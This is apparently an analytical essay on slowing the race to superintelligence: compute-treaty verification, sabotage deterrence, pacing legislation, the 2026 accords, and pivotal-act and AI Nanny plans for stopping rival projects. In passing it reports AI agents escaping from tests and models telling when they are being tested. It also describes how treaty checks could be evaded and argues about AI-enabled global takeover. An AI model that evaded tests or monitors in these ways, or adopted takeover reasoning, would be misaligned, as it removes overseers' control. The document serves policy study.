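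In the earlier example of that model, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 gave a safety level of 0.4. Suppose the firms value a dollar given to good causes at 80 cents. If they promise half of the winnings, the effective enmity falls to 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. If they promise about 65%, the leader takes complete precautions. The leader also benefits, because it gets a certain prize worth 0.87 instead of a 40% chance of a prize worth 1. In this example, the leader gains from some version of the clause as long as it values a donated dollar at more than about 29 cents.

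The result depends heavily on the model, in which safety responds very strongly to enmity. In Tan's example, sharing had no effect until the loser received at least 40% of the value. It is also unclear how to share military or political power, which may matter more to a government than money.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that nobody gives up an advantage by signing early. They also find that firms seldom want to withdraw once they know who is ahead, because withdrawing would return them to a more dangerous race. But after the race, the winner has no selfish reason to pay and may be powerful enough to ignore a court.

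### The case against delay

Waiting has costs too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served people well might cure most diseases and even aging. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, if:

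(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97%. This figure is the break-even point for average life expectancy and is a poor guide to what risk is acceptable. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

His later models include that option, and the best choice in them is usually a delay of less than ten years. Waiting gains almost nothing if safety research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if the research is very fast. He would often move quickly until the dangerous system exists, then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point because researchers can study the real system, whereas they would learn less during an earlier pause. He adds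 that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would immediately prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would save more people now living than it would lose, provided the delay cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.8 percentage points. In Gan's model, the first year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by 28 percentage points. Bostrom's argument is therefore weak against a delay of a year or two in which safety research advances quickly, though it is strong against waiting for decades while that research stands still.

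It also counts only people alive today. According to a note at the head of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom had planned to cover the survival of humanity as a whole but left it out for length. Counting future generations would make extinction far worse relative to a delay. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

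The other fear is that less careful developers will use the delay to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* argues that this need not be disastrous, because a rival that has caught up shares the danger and may have reason to slow down too. That depends on the rival seeing the danger. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which objected that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence.

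The delay also gives new competitors time to enter. Gan assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it slows down. Over the 51 extra months of the common rule, it would grow more than 300-fold. If outsiders' computing power grew at a similar rate, many of them could eventually do what only three companies can do at the start, and the rule would have to cover them too.

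## Agreements to slow down and how to check them

A shared rule has to hold for years, even when companies and governments would gain by breaking it. The parties therefore have to agree on a limit that outsiders can measure, such as the amount of computing used to train one model. A promise to develop AI responsibly isn't enough, because nobody can tell when a rival has stopped keeping it. The parties also have to catch a breach before the violator benefits, and respond with a penalty that outweighs the benefit.

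Suppose a forbidden training run takes 100 days and the other parties need 30 days to stop it, so inspectors have to find it within the first 70. If they visit each data center at random about once a month, and any visit exposes the run, they have a 10% chance of arriving too late. With two visits a year, the chance is 68%. A developer that would gain 10 by finishing the run and lose 20 if caught in time can expect to lose 17 under monthly visits, but to gain slightly under half-yearly visits. A bigger penalty would restore the deterrent if the developer believed that somebody would impose it, but perhaps nobody could if the run produced a superintelligence.

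### Counting chips and inspecting data centers

The most detailed plan for checking such a limit is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It bases its checks on AI chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and they are expensive, specialized and made by very few companies.

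The first step is to find the chips that already exist. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and short-notice inspections of suspicious buildings. They would count new chips as they leave the factory. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a similar system of accounts. Every advanced chip has a unique identifier, and governments regularly report the locations of the chips and of the machines that make them. Owners may keep the most powerful chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and facilities that destroy them, or in transit for a limited time. A large stock of chips anywhere else is itself a breach, so inspectors don't have to prove how the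 owner used it.

The next step is to inspect the data centers. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would check whether the chips at monitored sites are running existing models for customers or training new ones. At first they would need constant physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking, so inspectors could visit less often.

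To estimate the size of a training run, inspectors multiply four numbers:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each × share of top speed achieved × time

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and a well-run site might achieve half of that. At that rate, ten thousand of them running for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. That is 86 times the draft's limit of 10^24, above which it bans training. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Ten thousand chips and their cooling use more than 10 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes, so an operator would struggle to hide them but could more easily lie about what they were doing.

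Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow, and many later models took far more. People could keep using existing models.

Staff can reveal violations that inspectors would miss by counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them and offer them a safe way to report violations. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If fear of dismissal or prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, that falls to 18%. Legal protection for whistleblowers therefore makes detection much more likely, but a government that runs the secret project itself will not offer any.

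### What escapes the inspectors

Better algorithms are the biggest gap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could own without monitoring, would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After three more years of such progress, the same chips could reach the same capability in four weeks. A single discovery can also equal about two years of this progress. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

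For this reason the draft restricts research as well as chips. It acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but says there is no alternative, because ordinary home computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. The research limits are also the hardest part to check, because a researcher can have an idea anywhere, while a limit on chips doesn't require anyone to police ideas.

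Developers could also spread their computing across many sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could together perform 10^24 operations in about a week if communication between them caused no slowdown, but ordinary internet connections would slow them a lot. The inspectors' best defense is to notice the purchase of the 1,600 chips, which would cost $50 million.

A company can also keep a model secret, using it internally for months before outsiders see it. Even inspectors who know how much computing went into the model may not know what it can do. A limit on capability would address the danger more directly than a limit on computing, but it is harder to enforce when models can tell that they are being tested.

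Small, narrow systems fall almost completely outside these controls, partly by design. Scher and colleagues want to preserve useful applications such as self-driving cars, and they would require no permission for models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations. Some of the biological design tools that threaten DNA screening need little computing, so checking DNA orders is a much better defense against them than counting chips.

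The draft also assumes that countries stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If a model can already do much of the work of AI research, inspectors have to control how people use it, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures. This was still a future concern in late 2025, but models now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so the plan seems to have a gap.

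### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Chip inspection borrows heavily from nuclear arms control. Enriching uranium and making advanced chips both take rare equipment, so a treaty can control the uranium or the chips without relying on anyone's good intentions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month, because a state might need only weeks to turn it into a weapon.

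The record of nuclear non-proliferation is mixed but better than many people expected. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret program before the 1991 Gulf War because they mainly visited sites Iraq had declared. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons, after more than half a century in which many others could have built them.

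The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in some important ways. The amount of computing needed for a given AI model shrinks every year. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had shrunk as fast, 25 kilograms would have become about 100 grams after five years, and inspectors would have had an impossible job. A thief who copies a model also leaves the original in place, so checking an inventory would not reveal the theft. And most AI chips do ordinary commercial work, so inspectors would have to look closely at private companies' trade secrets.

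A country might also gain more by breaking an AI treaty than by breaking a nuclear one. A country that builds its first nuclear bomb still faces rivals with hundreds, but the first country to build superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals.

### A treaty, a threat of sabotage and a law

The MIRI draft is one of three prominent proposals that differ in what they limit and who would enforce the limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes American legislation.

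| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Any state's bid to dominate the others through AI | Rival states' intelligence agencies | Rival states, through sabotage |
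| Amodei's plan | The use of new models in AI research, and the industry's rate of progress | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside companies | The US government |

Under the MIRI draft, the two leading powers would run an executive council. They would bring in nearly every other country with security guarantees, access to AI for permitted uses and, if necessary, sanctions. As a last resort, members could disrupt a project that refused to stop. The halt might last decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

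The obvious criticism is that neither government wants this. Scher and colleagues agree but argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. They also propose starting with small steps, such as sharing information. That is a fair answer for a plan meant to be ready when needed, but waiting makes the plan harder to carry out because chips spread and algorithms improve.

Another criticism is that governments could use the tracking of chips and researchers to oppress people. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because they think it is smaller than the risk of the present course, which might leave between one and ten people in control of the first superintelligence. Their argument is more convincing to readers who think superintelligence is likely in the next few years than to those who expect it in 2060, who have little reason to accept the surveillance now.

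Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can deter each other from building superintelligence without a treaty. They expect a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence to sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those fail, by attacking data centers. They think this threat makes each side hold back. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on how a conflict would escalate and by building data centers away from cities.

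Critics object that nobody can tell when the red line has been crossed. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, on partial information. A state that misjudges the timing could start a war over an ordinary training run or act too late to achieve anything. A state that expects sabotage may also bury or scatter its data centers. Supporters can reply that even an uncertain threat can make a government cautious, that the largest data centers are visible and fragile, and that fear of a mistaken attack gives both sides a reason to admit inspectors. The last reply seems the best, but it makes sabotage a way to enforce an agreement rather than a substitute for one.

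*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists the five parts of Amodei's plan. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally. The government or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its training or release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with about as much access as employees. A much stronger new model could not help build its successors until a waiting period had passed. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. The fifth part would moderate the industry's overall rate of progress.

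A 75-day wait delays the next model by less than 75 days, because researchers can keep using the older models. Suppose they would need 12 months to build the next model without AI, the old model doubles their speed and the new one triples it. If they can use the new model at once, they need 4 months. If they have to use the old one for the first 75 days, they need about 25 days more. But if the new model would make them ten times as fast, the same wait adds 60 days, stretching the project from 36 days to 96. So the rule slows ordinary progress only a little and has most effect when AI begins to improve itself quickly, which is when Amodei wants a speed limit. A company could weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significantly" greater than the last.

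Critics of slowing down usually object that China would catch up. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. A six-month lead would allow about seven delays of 25 days, or three of 60. Amodei would protect that lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, denying China remote use of data centers and guarding American models against theft. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety. Beijing seems to have little reason to cooperate closely with a plan intended to keep it behind, although it might still share warnings about accidents.

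MIRI's team would call the plan too weak, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and developers who take slower steps may still build a dangerous one. Amodei considers a halt impossible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

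### What exists in December 2026

In July 2026 AI researchers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By late September more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed it, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but it didn't ask for a slowdown. On 12 September the leaders of the four biggest American laboratories went further and all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

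On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) joined President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not commit them to slow down. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish their audits. In that paper's model, the accord does not slow the race at all, because every company gains as much from speed as before.

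The first deadlines were announced on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the companies have until the end of the year to form their internal teams and hire auditors, again with no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

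An auditor has a reason to be lenient toward a company that chooses and pays it, as investors in the energy company Enron learned in 2001. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. This is a good question, though she has an interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited assessments of this kind.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

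The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month, after their agents had escaped from tests. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU can act only once a product reaches the market, which may be too late for a dangerous model that its developer uses internally.

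| Measure | Limits speed? | Requires outside checks? | Carries penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No, asks for tools to do so | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | Yes, by auditors the companies hire | No |
| Paris Call | No | Only "where appropriate" | No |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | No | The Commission can evaluate models | Yes |

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) covers state laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. These laws could supply some of the information that a speed limit on AI development would need.

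The United States and China have done little more than begin to communicate about AI. Amodei mentions steps the White House took in September towards a hotline on which the two countries would report AI incidents to each other. A hotline would not restrain either country, but it might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters a good deal if both are threatening sabotage.

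So far only individual companies have limited their own speed. Stanton reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before a new model may do research on improving later ones, and has put off training its next model from November to January. In the example above, where the new model triples the researchers' speed, a 14-day wait would set them back less than five days. Amodei himself says nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company can endanger the public by defecting.

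A binding American law is possible but not close. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and override the states' own AI laws. Democrats, who favor more regulation, take control of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

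### Whether the rules protect established firms

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Suppose audits, evaluators and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a newcomer with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. The large company might willingly pay that much to get rid of competitors.

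People who want regulation worry about this too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no rules are needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic drew criticism in October over a draft bill it had reportedly shown lawmakers. The draft would let the government act against advanced models only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, and critics said that it let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. The power to block models in Amodei's November plan sounds considerably broader.

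The charge fits some rules much better than others. Lawmakers can exempt small developers from audits by setting a threshold, and a waiting period for much stronger models restricts the leading developer most. The MIRI draft is more open to the charge than it looks, because today's leaders could keep selling models trained with far more than 10^24 operations while newcomers could not train models to rival them. MIRI does not intend to help OpenAI, but its draft would still protect existing leaders from new competitors.

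In most of the race models, fewer competitors mean less danger, so a rule that shuts out newcomers might make the world safer while enriching the firms that asked for it. A company's profit from a rule therefore doesn't prove that the rule is bad, but it is a good reason to have someone other than the company write the details.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which people harmed by an AI can sue its maker. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that strict liability rules take effect in Europe on 9 December. Liability doesn't require a licensing office, which the industry could capture. It should work well for ordinary harm but works badly for catastrophes, because the worst would leave nobody to sue, and even after a lesser one a company can't pay out more than it owns.

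Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, because they are competitors jointly holding back a product. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites lawyers who think that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. American guidance allows some joint research and standard-setting if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. An agreement on the pace of research would be easier to defend than one on prices, but companies would be at much less legal risk if a law required them to slow down.

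## Using a lead in narrow AI to stop other projects

An agreement to slow down needs the consent of the people it would restrain. A government or company far enough ahead could instead stop the others by force, and several writers have asked how AI might help it do so. They disagree mainly about how capable that AI would have to be.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI that would look after the world for up to 200 years and then hand control to a more intelligent one. He wanted to delay the Singularity, the arrival of AI vastly beyond human intelligence, until people knew how to make it go well. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers delaying it forever.

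The nanny would watch the world through surveillance systems and act through a huge number of robots. Goertzel would program it to block technologies that threatened its work, to fight disease and scarcity, and to avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would be strongly inhibited from changing these goals or quickly making itself more intelligent. It would give up its role once humanity had matured.

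Goertzel called the idea of an AI nanny "odious", but he said the same of government and thought both were necessary. He thought that nobody can halt technology and that each advance lets smaller groups do more damage. Nobody knew how to build a superintelligence that would stay Friendly while it rewrote itself. He thought a nanny that hardly changed itself would be a very difficult but ordinary engineering project.

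Leaving out self-improvement removes one of the hardest problems. But *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the idea, reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon thought a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. The nanny would have to judge correctly what billions of people would oppose, and keep listening to them even though it controlled the robots. Goertzel wanted it to be only mildly superhuman, by which he meant roughly as far above people as people are above apes. Muehlhauser and Bostrom used almost the same comparison to explain why superintelligence is dangerous.

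Goertzel expected little trouble turning an AI built around explicit goals, like the OpenCog system he worked on, into a nanny. He expected more trouble with an AI whose designers poorly understood how it worked. Today's leading models have no list of goals that a programmer can edit, so by his standard it would be hard to turn one into a nanny. He also imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the nanny took over, and he answered only "Oops."

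### Turchin's narrow version

In 2018 Turchin proposed a version of the nanny without superhuman intelligence. He assumed that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so the only safe course is not to build general AI. But no authority can stop everyone from building it, and he thought people needed powerful AI to protect them from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. He concluded that general AI must "exist and non-exist simultaneously". His solution was a system without general intelligence that would get its strength from enormous amounts of data and its owner's resources.

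The plan has four steps. First, a state gains a decisive strategic advantage through narrow AI and knows it has one. It then uses the advantage to take control of the world. Next, it sets up a worldwide surveillance system, which Turchin calls AI Police, to find dangerous AI research and other threats. Finally, it bans advanced AI research or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path.

Turchin thought the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower was most likely to have such an advantage. The American National Security Agency then had about 40,000 staff and a budget of around $10 billion, and was reportedly the world's largest employer of mathematicians. A secret agency can also read everyone else's published research without publishing its own. He recalled that people around the Singularity Institute in the 2000s thought governments were too stupid to take an interest in advanced AI.

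The state has to know that it is ahead, because acting on a guess would be reckless. In the late 1940s only the United States had nuclear weapons, but in 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which left its real progress unclear. Turchin thought the British codebreakers of the Second World War were in a better position. Germany kept using ciphers that it would have replaced if it had had similar codebreaking machines, so the British could infer that they were ahead. He therefore preferred an advantage in information. A state that can read its rivals' secrets also learns how strong they are, and it can later use the same system for policing, which it could not do with an AI that can only plan a war.

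The codebreaking example is less reassuring than Turchin makes it sound. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its submarines, and the British could not read their messages for about ten months. German codebreakers were reading British convoy signals for much of the same period. A state can therefore lose a lead in information suddenly, or have one without noticing that its enemy has one too.

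Turchin took his examples of policing from software already in use. Police in New Orleans had used a system from the American company Palantir to identify likely criminals from their social network activity. The Chinese company SenseTime held data on hundreds of millions of faces. He thought a narrow AI with a decisive advantage might look much like Palantir's system, though neither company's system could take over the world and he did not claim otherwise.

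He wrote that the plan "is not what we recommend" and called it potentially dangerous and immoral. He would have preferred a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, but he doubted that countries would create one without an obvious threat, such as an approaching asteroid. He also thought that even a peaceful committee would need AI Police. He was less cautious in his conclusion, where he wrote that the approach "could be our only chance" to stop a hostile superintelligence.

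### An AI for one decisive task

Yudkowsky and his colleagues developed a related idea, the pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, to which he contributed, defines it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice it usually means something that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. The definition is strict so that researchers can't call every useful piece of work pivotal. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would not count.

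One of Arbital's examples is an AI that copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each of them would have 10,000 years to work on alignment in one calendar year, so they would no longer have to hurry, though they might still fail.

The AI would not need good values in general if it could carry out one such task safely. *Limited AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that a task of limited scope may require only limited powers. Builders could then leave a dangerous ability unused, which is easier than making sure the AI always uses it well. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a possible AI that understands materials extremely well but has little or no ability to model human minds. It might invent a new manufacturing technology and still be bad at manipulating its operators. It would be a general AI with restrictions, whereas Turchin's AI would be narrow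 from the start.

A forum post, *Three Minimum Pivotal Acts Possible by Narrow AI*, suggests combining the two ideas. It describes a system that is no more generally intelligent than GPT-3 but superhuman at building things atom by atom, taking over computers or persuading people. Its owner would use it to stop the AI laboratories and then work on alignment for as long as necessary. The post rates the manufacturing system as very unlikely and the other two as moderately likely.

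Readers replied that all three systems would be general superintelligences, because each would have to solve many kinds of practical problems to reach its goal. One reader added that the specialist would still need alignment to keep it from killing its owner, and that somebody would probably build an unstoppable general AI first. The post's writer conceded that a narrow superintelligence was probably impossible. The computer attacks of 2026 partly support the readers, since the AI behind them was general.

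### Too weak to help or too strong to be safe

In the version of his 2022 list that MIRI publishes, Yudkowsky complains that people keep proposing to use AI only for purposes that seem safe. He says a sponge is also safe, but building one doesn't stop a less careful company from destroying the world six months later. He guesses that two years after one developer can destroy the world, five more will be able to, so he argues that a safe AI has to do something big enough to stop them all. His usual example is burning the world's GPUs, which he says he doesn't advocate and means as a mild overestimate of the power required.

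An AI that is safe because it is weak can stop every other project only if doing so takes less power than the level at which an unaligned AI becomes dangerous to its owners. Yudkowsky thinks this is never the case: "There are no pivotal weak uses." Rival developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the developer trying to stop them. If that developer can't defeat them now, it needs an AI that can work out things the developer can't, and such an AI could use the same ability against its owner.

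This is a good argument but not a proof. A calculator does sums that its owner can't and endangers no one, and the codebreaking machines of the 1940s were just as harmless to the people who ran them. An AI becomes dangerous by having a wide range of abilities, such as anticipating people and adapting when they change their plans. Stopping developers who hide, move and fight back seems to require that same range. A pivotal act that needed only one difficult calculation could be safe, but nobody has found one. Arbital considers an AI that only proves theorems people chose in advance, with a separate program to check the proofs. It would be very safe, but no known theorem would stop the race if proved.

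A more hopeful proposal, from a comment reproduced in *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*, is to keep a task AI ignorant of so much physics and human biology that it could not take over the world, and to accept only answers that people can check. That might work for alignment research, but it is harder to see how an AI deliberately kept this ignorant could shut down laboratories. The proposal also conflicts with how today's developers get their best results, which is by training on nearly everything people have written.

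Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can remove one ability from a general AI and keep the rest. According to *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and the alignment researcher John Wentworth think nobody can do this securely without ruining the system, but Paul Christiano and the staff of the major AI companies don't share this view. Yudkowsky's reason is that skill in one domain can often be derived from more general skills. Developers have already seen this happen with programming and hacking, though one pair of closely related skills doesn't show that it happens everywhere.

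The same difficulty affects AIs that developers make safe by capping their abilities. Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2008 chapter that capped AIs make no difference to the outcome if they can neither defeat uncapped ones nor prevent people from building them. If ninety-nine developers cap their AIs but can't stop the hundredth from building an uncapped one, the uncapped AI determines what happens to everyone.

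Goertzel's AI nanny must not quickly increase its own intelligence. A critic asked how it would recognize a smarter rival in time, and Goertzel compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. That answers the question, but it relies on the same huge gap in intelligence that makes the nanny so hard to align. Turchin's narrow AI has no such gap, so it would need other help to recognize a rival in time.

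### What a powerful state adds

Turchin argued that a nuclear superpower could achieve far more with an AI no better than a civilian one, because it already has soldiers, spies, sensors and computing power. If the police can close a laboratory, the AI only has to find it. A reader of one of the essays against pivotal acts described the trade-off more generally. Someone with unlimited technical ability would need no political ability, and vice versa, but any realistic plan needs some of both.

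If stopping a project takes power P and the state contributes S, the AI has to supply only P − S. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that S is 100 and that an unaligned AI becomes dangerous at 40. Stopping a company at home takes 30 and stopping a small foreign country takes 90, so the state needs no AI for either. Stopping a nuclear rival takes 180, so the AI would have to supply 80, twice the dangerous level. In this example, a safe narrow AI makes the difference only against opponents slightly too strong for the state alone, those that take between 100 and 140 to stop. Turchin's reply is sound, but it helps least against the rival that matters most, because that rival has nuclear weapons and spies of its own.

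Narrow AI looks more useful for finding secret projects than for defeating them. Governments often have the power to close a laboratory but don't know that it exists. A program could search records of chip sales and electricity use for signs of one without endangering the program's owner. But if the great powers agreed to a limit, their inspectors could use the same program with everyone's consent, and no country would need to conquer another.

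Worldwide policing would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose 20 secret projects start each year and the AI Police catch 99% of them in time. After five years, the chance that at least one has escaped is 63%. If the police watch ten million people and wrongly suspect one in a thousand each year, they will also investigate 10,000 innocent people to find that year's 20 projects. Turchin wanted a system without blind spots, and worried that the worst one would be at its center, where nobody watches the people in charge. He wondered whether letting everybody watch everybody would avoid this.

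Even successful policing might only postpone the problem. Arbital lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technology as only a borderline pivotal act. Thomas Cederborg argued in October 2024 that shutting down all competing projects might not gain much time because of "Internal Time Pressure". Turchin argued that a world government might fail to foresee new dangers if it never developed better AI, and would still have to solve the control problem if it did.

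The plan also suits today's AI less well than it did the AI of 2018, when Turchin wrote that narrow AI was advancing while general AI lagged behind. He hoped a state could act before general AI caught up, though he thought any decisive advantage might last no more than a year. General models have since overtaken narrow ones in many of the domains he had in mind, so a state that wanted a lead today would probably start from a general model. It would then have to worry about whether its own AI was safe, which is the problem the narrow AI Nanny was supposed to avoid.

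### War and tyranny

If a state overestimates its advantage, its attempt to take over the world could start a world war. Turchin admitted that the plan amounts to waging war on the whole world without the unlimited advantage that only a superintelligence could guarantee. States that overestimate their strength are also the most likely to try. If three equally strong countries each misjudge their own strength, the one that overestimates itself the most will be the most tempted to act.

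Success could be almost as bad as failure. Turchin expected that a global government with total surveillance might become a permanent tyranny, grow corrupt and provoke its opponents to terrorism. Tyrannies usually end because officers change sides, people revolt or a foreign enemy wins a war. A world state would have no foreign enemies, and its AI Police could find conspiracies as well as hidden laboratories.

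Suppose an attempt has an 80% chance of success, failure leads to nuclear war, and 30% of successes lead to lasting tyranny. The chance of a good outcome is then 80% × 70% = 56%. If all bad outcomes are equally bad, the attempt is worthwhile only if holding back carries a risk of more than 44%. The plan should therefore appeal only to people who are both very pessimistic about AI and very confident in their own government. Turchin thought a real attempt would more likely be motivated by nationalism or sectarianism than by concern for AI safety, which makes a good outcome even less likely.

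Goertzel tried to guard against tyranny by limiting the nanny to 200 years and recommending that an open, democratic and international project build it. He gave its builders a strange reason not to secretly program it to obey them alone, which was that other people would suspect them of it and might torture them for the password.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, another forum post, argues that aligned AI would not remove these dangers. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first general AI will have no miraculous weapons, and its owner could stop other projects only by sabotage and close monitoring. Trying this could fail or escalate into a nuclear war. But if nobody tries, more and more people will control AIs that can improve themselves, and whoever attacks first will probably win. The first attacker may well be the worst of these people, because decent people hesitate to risk mass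 destruction.

One reader saw a contradiction, since if the first attack usually wins, a well-meaning developer who acted first should win too. The reply was that acting first can succeed and still be very bloody, and that decent people may put it off until it would be bloodier. The reader still seems right about who could win, so the disagreement is over who would be willing to try. The post ends with the hope that the first group with such an AI will declare a worldwide halt, share the benefits widely and use as little force as possible.

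### Harm from the intention alone

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022) that a plan to stop other projects by force can do harm years before anyone carries it out. He wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with a safe general AI should forcibly shut down all the others. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to agree.

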